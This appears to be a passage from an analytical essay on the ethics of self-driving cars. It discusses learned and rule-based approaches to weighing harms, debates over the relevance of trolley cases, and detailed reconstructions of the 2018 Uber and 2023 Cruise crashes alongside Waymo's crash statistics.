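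Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, tested reinforcement learning from human feedback. They wrote 200 scenarios in which braking could not prevent a crash and described each with 40 numbers, including the car's speed, its number of passengers, and the number of pedestrians in each direction. The software could stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. Two people from a college population, neither of whom had studied ethical theory, looked at pairs of manoeuvres and chose the more ethical one in each pair. A reward model then learned to give manoeuvres scores that predicted these choices, much as Noothigattu and colleagues' models predicted voters' choices. The researchers then trained the driving software for two million steps to earn a high reward, 70% of which came from the learned score and the rest from a fixed safety score.

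Mbrice and colleagues compared the software's choices with a rulebook that defined the utilitarian answer in each scenario as the manoeuvre that would hit the fewest pedestrians. In the 40 scenarios kept for testing, the software trained on human feedback matched this answer only 17 times (42.5%). When they removed the feedback and trained the software directly on a fixed reward, agreement peaked at 90.3%. They also ran a "Kantian" version, in which the correct answer was always to stay on course. The software learned this easily, but the result served only to check that the training worked. Always staying on course would also be a crude reading of Kant, who never held that people must continue in the direction they are already going.

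Mbrice and colleagues report that the software trained on feedback chose self-sacrifice over minimising casualties in about half of the scenarios, because the raters had rewarded that choice. They conclude that such training teaches ethics as people practise it rather than as philosophers define it.

The details support a more mundane explanation. The software never swerved left, although left was the utilitarian answer in 100 of the 200 scenarios. Admiration for self-sacrifice might explain why it rejected the option with the fewest casualties, but not why it swerved right and never left. Software that ignored the scene and always swerved left would have matched half of the 200 answers, more than the software's 42.5%. Mbrice and colleagues note that the reward model had overfitted to noise in the raters' preferences, meaning it had learned accidents of the data as if they were rules. They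 also accept that two raters can't represent people in general.

The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether a machine can learn moral judgement. Its design is more informative, because some of its features would remain even with a thousand raters. The software receives the scene as 40 numbers, so someone else has already interpreted it. Once training ends, the software always takes the manoeuvre it learned to favour most, and it learns nothing from a case the raters never considered. Its objective is still set in advance, but nobody chose the weights directly and nobody can easily read them. People who, like Chatfield, want to contest the car's priorities would find this objective harder to challenge than a written formula.

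Human judgement also keeps developing after childhood. A driver who passes too close to a cyclist and gets shouted at may feel ashamed and drive differently the next day. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that useful military robots would need to interpret and respond to human blame in a similar way. A car that did this would come closer to having judgement, but its objective would keep changing after regulators approved it.

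### When to cross a solid line

Another approach keeps the reasons visible and checks each path against them. Researchers at Delft University of Technology have tried this on the everyday problem of a slow cyclist where solid lines forbid overtaking. Most human drivers would look ahead, cross the line and give the cyclist plenty of room, but a car that treats traffic law as a hard constraint will stay behind until the line ends.

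Suryana and colleagues interviewed 18 specialists in automated driving, 12 from universities and 6 from industry, about what a car should consider when it plans a manoeuvre. The researchers identified 13 kinds of reason in the answers to their general questions, including legal compliance, fairness, efficiency, comfort and local custom. They also showed the specialists a video of the cyclist problem, in which the passenger has an important meeting, the cyclist is riding at half the car's speed, and the opposite lane is empty. In this case the specialists consistently put safety first and were more flexible about the law.

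Their general answers show how hard that flexibility is to specify. Several experts regarded traffic law as a moral baseline, and one thought that a car should stop at a red light even when there is no danger, out of respect for shared norms. Another would let a car exceed the speed limit to keep up with traffic if driving more slowly would be riskier, but would have it obey the rules at roundabouts even where local drivers ignore them. Both verdicts could follow from a rule that a car may break the law only when obeying it is more dangerous. But that rule would probably keep the car behind the cyclist, because following slowly is inconvenient and not especially dangerous, so allowing the car to overtake would require a further exception.

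Suryana and colleagues propose a framework that puts safety first and permits limited departures from the law when strict obedience would undermine important values. This is sensible guidance for a person, but a programmer would still have to define which values are important enough and how large a departure is justified. McDowell would expect any such definition to fail in some cases.

Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, turned the problem into numbers. They took the idea from a real case in which Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta software stayed behind a cyclist on a no-passing road. In their simulation the cyclist rides at 5 km/h on a rural road with a 30 km/h limit and no oncoming traffic. The car can overtake with a small, medium or large gap, or stay behind. Each path gets a score:

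S = B × (w1 × F1 + w2 × F2 + w3 × F3)

F1 measures how well the path satisfies a policymaker, who wants the car to keep to its lane. F2 does the same for the driver, who wants to save time, and F3 for the cyclist, who wants enough space and doesn't want a car close behind for long. Each w is the weight given to one person's reasons. B, a balance factor, equals 1 when the weights are equal and falls to 0 if any weight is 0.

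With equal weights, overtaking with the smallest gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. Giving much more weight to the cyclist favoured the largest gap, and giving much more to the policymaker favoured staying behind. Small changes in the weights sometimes switched the choice. Suryana and colleagues stress that they use the method to reveal such tensions, not to endorse breaking the law. The method also doesn't determine what the weights should be.

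The result with equal weights is odd for a method meant to respect everyone's reasons, since the winning path gives the cyclist the least room of the three ways of overtaking. The scoring functions help explain this. When the car is d metres over the line, the policymaker's score at that moment is e^(−0.2d), so a car one metre over still scores 0.82. The driver's score falls at the same rate for every second spent behind the cyclist beyond a set limit, reaching 0.37 after five such seconds. The cyclist's score also falls if the car follows closely for too long. Two of the three scores therefore fall when the car stays close behind for too long, while the penalty for crossing the line remains mild. A police officer might give the car a score of zero as soon as it crossed, and Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that some people see compliance this way.

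The balance factor does not change which path the car chooses. If the driver's weight is 0.6 and the others are 0.2 each, it cuts the scores of all four paths by the same proportion, more than half, so their ranking stays the same. The factor can show that a set of weights neglects somebody, but it does not protect that person from the resulting choice unless someone changes the weights.

This method, too, supplies a pre-set objective, with people's reasons as its terms. Researchers chose whose reasons to include, how quickly each score should fall and how to combine them. Outsiders can inspect it, though, which is a clear advantage over learned feedback. Suryana and colleagues point out that an analyst can also work backwards from a path to the weights that would have favoured it. A regulator who hasn't seen a manufacturer's code could use this to ask why the company's cars pass cyclists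 so closely. But if a cyclist looks over one shoulder before turning across the road, none of the three scores will change until the cyclist moves.

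## Whether trolley cases are a sound guide to self-driving cars

Keeling's skidding motorcyclist, Kauppinen's racing students and the Moral Machine's 13 dilemmas are all imagined emergencies. In a strict trolley case, someone must choose between two actions with known outcomes, each of which harms somebody. If such cases are a poor guide to real cars, that weakens the case for rights more than the case for utilitarianism, because much of the evidence that defenders of rights offer against minimising harm consists of people's judgements about these cases.

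### A tram and a truck

Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, start from a case that closely resembles the trolley problem. A heavy truck leaves its lane and heads for a self-driving car with five passengers. The car can save them only by swerving onto the pavement, where it will probably kill an elderly pedestrian. Nyholm and Smids find three differences between this case and the trolley problem.

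One difference is who decides and when. The bystander at the lever decides alone, on the spot, and knows only a few facts. Engineers, lawyers, manufacturers and citizens decide together how a car will behave, long before any emergency, and can consider anything they think relevant. A human driver facing the truck is more like the bystander than a car's designers are. Nyholm and Smids add that different principles may suit the two situations. Minimising expected deaths seems more reasonable as an aim for people planning ahead than as a standard for judging a driver who panicked.

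Another difference is legal responsibility. Philosophy teachers usually tell students to ignore whether the person who pulls the lever would go to prison. The philosopher Allen Wood objects that real railways keep bystanders away from the switches, and that the law would hold anyone who meddled with a switch responsible for any resulting deaths. People who sell self-driving cars or allow them on the road can't ignore who would be legally responsible for a collision.

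Nyholm and Smids also point out that the outcomes in the truck case are uncertain. The car can't determine how much the truck is carrying, whether its driver will steer back, or whether the pedestrian will jump clear. Many people who would refuse to kill the pedestrian to save five others might accept a 1% risk of killing him, but trolley cases never involve that kind of judgement.

These differences are real, but how much they matter depends on what people use trolley cases for. Keeling sorts the objections to using them into four arguments and replies to each.

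### Whether such emergencies will happen

Engineers often say that self-driving cars will not face trolley cases. In 2016 Andrew Chatham, an engineer at Google, said the answer was "almost always 'slam on the brakes'". Ten years later David Twohig, who had worked for Waymo, called the problem a myth. *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir*, an August 2026 article in the French motoring publication Caradisiac, reports his view that a self-driving car should in theory never be unable to prevent an accident. The article adds a sceptical "Vraiment?" ("Really?"). The doubt is fair, because even a careful car can't control a truck that crosses the centre line.

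Manufacturers also say that they program cars to be safe, not to solve trolley problems. Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, a 2023 interview, gives the example of responsibility-sensitive safety, a set of rules for keeping a certain distance around the car. If everyone followed the rules, there would be no collisions, but some people will break them, and the car will still react in some way when they do.

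Rarity alone is a weak reason to dismiss trolley cases, because people drive so much that even very rare events can happen many times a year. Freewheeling's *Why Doesn't the AV Industry Care About the "Trolley Problem"?* cites an estimate that people drive 12 trillion miles a year worldwide. At a hypothetical rate of one trolley case per 12 billion miles, there would be about 1,000 a year.

Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, agrees that the rarity of trolley cases is no objection to using them, but raises a better objection. In a trolley case, the collision must be unavoidable, yet the car must have enough control to choose whom it hits. Himmelreich suspects that these conditions seldom occur together. If the car's systems have failed, it probably can't steer towards a particular person. If the car is working and moving slowly, it may have a choice, but hitting a wall would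 only injure the passenger, while hitting a pedestrian might kill the pedestrian. At a speed high enough to kill the passenger too, the car may not have enough time or grip to steer towards one or the other.

Himmelreich presents this only as a worry, and there are likely exceptions. The passenger is safe at low speed only if the danger comes from the car's own motion. Keeling describes a car on a two-lane bridge when a bus swerves into its lane. The car can brake and hit the bus, or steer into the side of the bridge. Its passengers could die even if the car is travelling slowly, because the bus is moving fast. The slow-speed argument is also about a choice between a pedestrian and a passenger. If the choice is between two pedestrians and a cyclist, no car body protects any of them, and a collision at moderate speed can kill them.

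Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, gives a physical reason for Chatham's advice. Braking and steering both depend on the tyres' limited grip on the road. A tyre pushed beyond that limit starts to slide, and a sliding tyre grips less than a rolling one. A car that swerves sharply must therefore either brake less, and so hit anything in its way at a higher speed, or risk a skid.

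In the earlier example, a car is travelling at 50 km/h when a child steps out 10 metres ahead. If the car brakes in a straight line, it hits the child at about 27 km/h. If it uses all its grip for steering, it can move at most about 1.5 metres sideways before it reaches the child. That might be just enough to miss, but the car would then hit anything beside the child at about 50 km/h. Davnall cites research in which a pedestrian hit at 50 km/h was more than five times as likely to die as one hit at 30 km/h. Skidding also endangers people in the car, because it can turn the car sideways. In an impact at 30 mph, a driver has about a 3% chance of dying if the car is hit from the front and 25% if it is hit from the side.

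Davnall argues that a car can't know enough about what it would hit to make a swerve worthwhile. Someone may be standing unseen behind the two people on the pavement, or the children in the road may run back towards the kerb just as the car swerves that way. To find out who is frail or has a criminal record, cars would have to collect data on everyone all the time. Davnall concludes that a car should always brake in a straight line when no other vehicle is involved.

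That condition excludes many serious crashes. Davnall calls the truck case "absurdly complex" and admits that hard braking is not always best when another vehicle is close behind. If a loose tarpaulin blows into the road while a large truck is tailgating the car, gentler braking may be safer, even though the car will hit the tarpaulin.

Davnall's conclusion also depends on a moral premise, because it recommends braking as the least risky policy overall. A utilitarian could accept braking for that reason, and a defender of rights could accept it because the car never steers into a bystander. If Davnall is right, the two theories disagree about fewer emergencies than philosophers supposed, but designers still need a reason to prefer the least risky policy. Hard braking is also only a policy for emergencies, and Krügel and Uhl point out that cars divide risk between people in regular traffic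 too.

Keeling replies that trolley cases can be useful even if they never happen. The ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume, amount and temperature, describes a gas whose particles take up no space. No such gas exists, yet the law predicts fairly well how many real gases behave. Similarly, Keeling argues, philosophers can use unrealistic cases to find out which features of an action make a moral difference.

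Keeling applies this to a claim by Julian De Freitas, Sam Anthony and George Alvarez that a driver's main safety goal is to avoid harm. Most people think a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five, so something other than harm must matter, and it may also matter on the road. This is a good argument against strict harm minimisation, but it is less fair to De Freitas and colleagues. They were discussing what makes a car safe, and avoiding harm can be the main safety goal even if other things matter morally.

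The reply refutes the claim that cases must be realistic to be relevant, but the comparison with physics is a weaker argument for trusting such cases. Physicists know that the gas law becomes inaccurate at high pressures and low temperatures because they can measure real gases. Nobody can similarly check when a verdict about a surgeon also applies to a car. Keeling puts the burden of proof on those who think it does not apply, but a particularist such as Dancy would say that a feature may count differently in each new case.

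### From certain deaths to risks

The argument from moral difference is that trolley cases leave out too much, such as who caused the danger and whether a manufacturer has a special duty to its passengers. Keeling replies that these omissions only prevent trolley cases from giving the whole answer. If letting someone die is less bad than killing them, that difference still matters even though fault matters too.

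Nyholm and Smids make a stronger objection, that reasoning about risk is "categorically different" from reasoning about known outcomes. Keeling replies that risk adds probabilities to the expected-utility formula but doesn't change what the values in it should measure. Trolley cases help people choose those values, which can reflect whether the car killed someone or only let them die. Designers need to decide if that distinction should count even when outcomes are uncertain.

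Davnall denies that questions of value can be separated so neatly from questions of risk, and borrows an example from the legal scholar Barbara Fried. Building any large stadium carries a small risk that a worker will die. A city that plans one has to decide how much to spend on safety, not whether to exchange a worker's life for entertainment, and the risk is part of that moral question from the start.

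A calculation shows the limits of Keeling's reply. Suppose everyone agrees that a car may not kill a pedestrian on the pavement to save its five passengers, who will otherwise certainly die. If each passenger's death counts as −1, killing the pedestrian must count as worse than −5, but the verdict doesn't settle how much worse. At −6, the car may expose the pedestrian to a risk of death of up to 83% to save them, since 6 × 0.83 is about 5. At −100, the limit is 5%.

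More trolley cases could narrow the range. Philosophers could ask how many lives the car would have to save before killing one person became permissible. Someone who answers "a hundred" should accept up to a 5% risk of killing one person to save five, if expected utility is the right way to treat risk. But that person might find a 5% risk outrageous, or think 10% acceptable, without being confused. They would then have a view about risk that philosophers could not discover from cases whose outcomes are known for certain.

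Keeling is right that trolley cases are relevant to what a car should value, but Nyholm and Smids are also right that the cases leave out the judgements a motion planner needs most often. Fried, quoted by Himmelreich, is harsher, saying that none of the principles philosophers have drawn from trolley cases "can handle the problem of garden-variety risk".

### Rules that a car could follow

Himmelreich's next objection is that the explicit principles people usually use to answer trolley cases may be of no use to engineers, because software that relies on a learned network may contain no rules that anyone can read.

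Keeling accepts this as a decisive objection to crash-optimisation algorithms, which take an unavoidable collision as input and return whom or what to hit. Keeling's example is Leben's maximin procedure. Such algorithms work only if the car can determine how many people are involved and how likely each is to survive, and if it follows explicit rules. Keeling would give trolley cases a more modest role, based on the distinction between a criterion of rightness and a decision procedure. Philosophers would use them to work out what makes a manoeuvre right, and engineers and others affected would then take those conclusions into account when designing the car. The car's software would not need to use trolley cases at all.

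Keeling may concede too much about rules. Many learned planners still score their paths, and engineers write the rewards that train them, so engineers can add an explicit moral term. The lack of knowledge is the more serious problem.

Roff also argues that a learning system would need hundreds or thousands of practice runs with trolley-like emergencies. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University let a drone crash 11,500 times to teach it to fly, but it would be unacceptable to train a car by letting it hit people. Simulation removes most of this difficulty, and Li and Okhrin already train their network by replaying rare dangerous moments. But engineers would still have to decide which action to reward.

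These objections don't rule out the modest role for trolley cases, but that role gives designers little guidance. A design team that learns from trolley cases that killing is worse than letting die still has to decide how much worse, and which of the car's possible paths would count as killing.

### A moral question or a political one

Himmelreich also objects that trolley cases are about what one person should do, when the real problem is how people who disagree can live under the same rules. Philosophers have argued about trolley cases for decades without agreeing, and most of the public will probably reject any principle that one side favours. Himmelreich therefore thinks society needs a political compromise.

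Keeling agrees that the public must broadly accept a car's values but denies that acceptance is enough. If people agreed on an immoral rule, there would still be a moral reason to reject it. People also accept many laws that rest partly on moral arguments, such as laws against theft and murder, so a moral argument about cars could win public support too.

This argument works against anyone who would simply add up preferences, as Noothigattu and colleagues' voting system does, but it is less effective against Himmelreich. Nyholm explains that Himmelreich has in mind the kind of public deliberation Rawls described, in which people with different moral views look for terms they can all accept. Citizens could use trolley cases in such a debate to explain why they object to a proposal. But they couldn't work out from the cases how to proceed when they still disagree, or who should make the final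 decision.

Wood objects to asking how to choose between the victims at all. Nyholm recounts that Wood admired the novelist Dorothy Allison's response to a case in which one lifeboat can reach either five people or one. Allison refused to choose and asked why nobody had provided more lifeboats. For cars, this objection resembles JafariNaimi's call to rethink mobility and city design, and it has the same limit, because cars must still drive on the existing roads.

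### The dilemma spread across a fleet

Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, who carried out the surveys on the social dilemma, have since defended a statistical version of the trolley problem. A car that keeps slightly further from cyclists and closer to lorries may never have to choose between two victims, but if millions of cars do this, it changes how many cyclists and how many car passengers die each year. Bonnefon and colleagues compare this with bull bars, the metal bars on the front of some large cars, which protect the vehicle but make it more dangerous to pedestrians.

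In the earlier example of a car between a lorry and a cyclist, small risks add up over many passes. On those invented figures, 100 million passes in the middle of the lane would lead to about 1,000 collisions with lorries and 1,000 with cyclists. If every car moved nearer the lorry, there would be about 1,500 with lorries and 600 with cyclists. An engineer who chooses the position nearer the lorry therefore accepts about 500 more collisions with lorries to prevent about 400 with cyclists.

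This version weakens two of the objections. It doesn't depend on a car that can no longer stop but can still choose whom to hit. It also restores something close to certainty about the totals. If the estimates are right and the collisions are independent, the total for each kind will probably be within a few dozen of the expected number, though nobody can predict who will be hit.

However, it also removes what made the trolley problem puzzling. Both lane positions endanger both groups as a side effect of driving past. Neither uses anyone as a means or redirects a threat from people already doomed to someone who was safe. The distinctions that philosophers drew from the lever and footbridge cases therefore do little to show which position is better. The number of people at risk, the severity of the possible harm and fairness matter much more, and designers can consider these without using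 trolley cases.

### Other choices that need attention

De Freitas and colleagues think trolley dilemmas should not guide engineering or policy. In later work with engineers, De Freitas proposed testing cars for common sense. A person who passes a driving test can usually be trusted to behave sensibly in situations the test didn't cover, but a car can't yet, so examiners need to test it in many more situations. They might roll a ball into the road and check whether the car slows down in case a child follows.

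Such tests would probably prevent more injuries than another study of trolley cases, because they deal with the moments before an emergency. But someone must still set the pass mark. If one car slows to 30 km/h for the ball and another to 15 km/h, they must decide whether both are careful enough and how much delay to other traffic is reasonable.

Roff argues that trolley cases distract from more important design choices. Engineers must decide how a car trades off conflicting aims, such as comfort and saving energy, and even the mathematical method they choose can favour some kinds of behaviour. Roff also asks who will benefit from self-driving cars. Shops may send them to customers in wealthy districts while poor neighbourhoods without a supermarket get no service, and cities may put up barriers to keep pedestrians out of the cars' way.

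Himmelreich gives an example, which no trolley case would have revealed, of how the law could make driving itself unfair. In the United States, damages for a death depend partly on the income the victim's dependants have lost. A manufacturer that wanted to limit its costs would therefore have a reason to make its cars drive more carefully in rich areas than in poor ones.

These examples show that a designer who thought only about trolley cases would miss a great deal, but not that trolley cases mislead designers about the narrower question of how to weigh harms. Keeling says that other issues, such as responsibility for crashes, deserve at least as much attention. The disagreement with Roff is therefore partly about how researchers should spend their time.

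### Badly made dilemmas

Kamm instead complains that writers on self-driving cars misuse the trolley problem. According to Nyholm, Kamm points out that philosophers carefully designed the original cases to test particular moral distinctions, and that many car dilemmas test none of them. Ladd (2021), in *Voitures autonomes, dilemmes moraux et éclipse du politique*, likewise argues that Foot never meant the tram case as a dilemma. In Ladd's view, experimental philosophers and the media have neglected the real questions behind it, including what makes a set of moral judgements consistent.

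The trolley problem is to explain why people judge similar cases differently, so a single dilemma can't raise it. A reader can decide whether the passenger or the child should die in Millar's tunnel case without identifying any principle. A pair of cases would be more useful. In both, a car could save five people but would kill a motorcyclist. In the first, it would hit the rider while swerving away from the five, and in the second, it would ram the rider to block a runaway truck. If people judged these cases differently, the reason might be that only the second uses the rider as a means.

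Kamm's complaint also answers Roff's argument that the trolley problem disappears whichever moral theory we adopt. Roff reasons that a utilitarian saves the greater number and a believer in rights may never kill anyone. But most believers in rights would turn the trolley, and Roff's argument doesn't explain why they may do so when the surgeon may not kill.

A carelessly written case can also imply that someone is at fault. Streetsblog's *The False Trolley Problem at the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025) objects to an imagined cyclist who is "blowing through a red light" in front of a self-driving car. In nearly a dozen American states, cyclists can legally ride through a red light if they slow down and check that it is safe. Readers who assume the cyclist is reckless have already assigned blame, which the case was supposed to leave open.

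These points count against treating the Moral Machine as research on the trolley problem, but not against Keeling, who compares pairs of cases. Nyholm has become more favourable since 2016 to comparing self-driving cars with trolley cases, and now recommends it as one method among several. Nyholm argues that even a critic who lists the differences between trolleys and cars learns what matters about cars. This is true but a weak defence, since a critic could learn much the same by comparing cars with lifeboats or vaccines.

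### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Part of the disagreement is factual, and researchers could test it by replaying recorded emergencies in a simulator and counting how often a car had at least two paths within its control, each of which would injure different people. If they almost never found such a case, Himmelreich's worry would be justified in practice. If they found many, they could then test whether straight-line braking did the least harm, including in crashes with several vehicles.

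Engineers could also build two planners that differ only in one term suggested by trolley cases, such as an extra penalty for endangering someone who would otherwise be safe. If the planners chose the same path in nearly all of several thousand realistic scenes, the philosophical dispute would make little difference to the software. If they often chose different paths, engineers would need to know which planner was better, and Keeling's use of trolley cases would have practical value.

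Surveys could test whether people's judgements about certain outcomes predict their judgements about risky ones. Researchers would ask people how many lives would have to be saved to justify killing one person, use the answers to calculate what risks those people should accept, and then ask them about the risks directly. A close match would support Keeling's separation of value from uncertainty, at least as a description of how people think. A poor match would support Nyholm and Smids, unless people changed their answers when the researchers pointed out the conflict.

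None of these studies could show whether people's verdicts about imagined cases are evidence of what is right. Himmelreich cites the philosopher Shelly Kagan's worry that our intuitions about trolleys respond to features with no moral significance. A utilitarian who uses that worry to dismiss the whole case for constraints must also stop treating the verdict about the surgeon as evidence, or find another reason why it is wrong to kill one patient for organs that would save five.

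## What real crashes show about what a car can know and interpret

A car can apply any objective people choose only to the scene as its software interprets it. Investigators have reconstructed two serious crashes in enough detail to tell whether the software's priorities were bad or its interpretation of the scene was wrong.

### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo XC90 that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crossing. Uber's software was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, used the car's data to work out what the software was doing. The timeline below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled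 by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label for Herzberg | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Will stay still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Will stay still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Will drive along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between the same two predictions |
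| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Will stay still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Will ride along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; too late to steer around it; holds back the brakes |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Operator takes the wheel |

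Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. It predicted that an unknown object would stay where it was and that a vehicle or bicycle would travel along its lane. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, and her successive positions would have shown this if the software had kept them. Each change of label also erased the evidence of where she was going, whereas in the earlier three-option example a changing classification altered only the odds that the objects ahead were people.

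The software could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crossing, but only after classifying the person as a pedestrian for long enough to measure their speed. It never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Uber could have foreseen the problem, because its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and their operators had occasionally met people crossing in the middle of a block. The assumption that people cross at crossings was not part of the objective function, but it affected what happened to Herzberg more than any weight on pedestrians' lives could have.

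The car was about 350 feet (107 metres) away when its radar first detected Herzberg. Steady braking at less than 2 metres per second squared, about what a driver uses for a red light, would have stopped it in that distance, without anyone having to weigh her life against anything. Better moral weights would not have helped at this stage either, because Geisslinger and colleagues' planner, given the same labels, would at times have estimated the harm to someone inside a vehicle. Herzberg was crossing illegally and had taken methamphetamine, which a theory of liability might count against her, but the software never classified her as a person who could be liable.

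In the last 1.2 seconds, by contrast, the software had correctly identified an imminent collision. Uber had defined an emergency as one requiring braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to step in, but it did not alert her. Uber added the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. After that second, the software would brake up to those limits if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would only slow the car gradually and sound an alert, because Uber had not programmed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

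That was a choice about what mattered, and a bad one by almost any standard. A car that minimised expected harm would have braked, because a slower impact does less damage, and no defender of rights or fairness would have objected. By a rough calculation, braking at 7 metres per second squared from the moment the software recognised the emergency would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 17 mph. If the car had also kept to Uber's limit on how fast braking could build up, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph. That limit makes for a smooth ride, but here it would have removed most of the benefit of braking without the one-second delay.

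Uber had also switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking during automated driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and there was no way to prioritise braking commands from both. Volvo later simulated its own system with 20 variations of Herzberg's speed and direction. The system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, and the car would have missed her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These figures are probably optimistic because the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The Volvo system had no ethics setting and needed only to detect that somebody was in the way.

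The NTSB identified the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone, and listed Uber's poor safety management among the contributing factors. In the software, a misreading created the emergency and a design rule made it worse. Uber later changed both, so that the software keeps an object's history when its label changes and brakes hard even when it can no longer avoid a collision.

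### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Cruise (2024) released a report it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, together with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the two documents' timelines and drew rather harsher conclusions from them.

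The robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. When the light turned green, both drove across the junction towards a crosswalk on the far side, where a woman began to cross against the signal.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | The woman steps into the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane and enters the Nissan's |
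| −4.7 | about 15 | She stops, with oncoming traffic blocking her way |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 | about 17.6 | The software loses track of her, then detects her on and off |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | The software orders braking and steering |
| 0 | 18.6 | The robotaxi hits her, and the software records a side impact |
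| +0.23 | | The left front wheel runs over her |
| +1.78 | 0 | The robotaxi stops |
| +1.83 | | It sets off again to pull over |
| +5.8 | | The wheel sensors disagree, and the software orders another stop |
| +8.8 | 0 | It stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |

The software misclassified a frontal impact as a side impact because the collision detector relied on the woman's last tracked position. Just before the collision, the car's own body blocked the relevant lidar sensors' view of all of her except a raised leg. The car was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a person, but to pull over to the outermost lane after a side collision. It was already in that lane, but the stored map had the edge of the lane wrong, so the software searched for somewhere else to stop. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time,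 but the software detected her legs only briefly and never identified or tracked them.

Cruise's consultants at Exponent concluded that the root cause of the dragging was the software's error about where the car had hit the pedestrian. Because of that error, the car tried to get out of traffic, as its designers intended after a minor bump. Misclassification was not to blame, since the software treated any object that was not a vehicle as a pedestrian. Exponent added that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without looking.

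This last remark points to a fault that better sensors alone would not fix. The driver Exponent describes may not know where the pedestrian is either, and stays put for that reason. Suppose, with invented numbers on a scale from 0 to 1, that driving off with someone under the car does 0.3 of additional harm, while blocking the lane for a minute does 0.0003 of expected harm because another vehicle might hit the car. A car that minimised expected harm would then stay still whenever the chance that someone was underneath exceeded one in a thousand. The chance is surely higher than that just after the car has hit something that might be a person. The software treated its best guess about the collision as certain, so it decided without the probabilities it would have needed to minimise expected harm.

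Koopman objects to the same decision from an engineer's point of view. The car moved off a twentieth of a second after stopping, although remote staff connected to it within about five seconds of the impact. If it had waited briefly for their advice, it probably would not have dragged the woman. Koopman suspects that public criticism of robotaxis that had stopped and blocked the streets may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars move quickly. If so, part of the failure did lie in the objective, which gave too much weight to keeping traffic flowing. Cruise then recalled 950 vehicles, and NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, recorded the defect as a car pulling over when it should have stayed still.

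The first impact is more contentious. Exponent concluded that the robotaxi might not have been able to avoid it even by reacting to the Nissan's collision, and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. The claim about the human driver is plausible, because people typically take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and the car would have needed about another second to stop. But Exponent also calculated that the robotaxi would have missed her if it had begun braking 0.78 seconds before impact. The Nissan hit her more than two seconds before that point, in full view of the robotaxi's cameras, so Koopman seems right that the software had time to react.

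The software had predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman that were consistent with a collision, but it checked such predictions only for conflicts with the robotaxi's own route. Cruise employees called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an impact "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Philosophers have this sort of case in mind when they doubt that designers can foresee everything. A driver who had never imagined such a crash would still have had reason to slow down on seeing a woman stranded in front of a moving car in the next lane.

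Koopman also points out that the robotaxi sped up from 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because the software correctly predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. But California law requires drivers to take due care and reduce speed, or otherwise act as needed, for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and a car that had done so would have had more room when she came back. How far a planner should rely on a confident prediction is a question about its objective, since a larger safety margin makes trips slower.

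All of this calls for some caution because Cruise supplied the data and the published version of Exponent's analysis is heavily redacted. Koopman advises readers to assume that both documents present the company as favourably as possible.

### How often Waymo's cars crash

Two crashes, one involving a test vehicle, are weak evidence of how often today's cars misread a scene. Waymo's cars have driven much further than Cruise's did. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. It compares its crashes on ordinary streets with those average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, regardless of who was at fault.

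| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag inflated in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |

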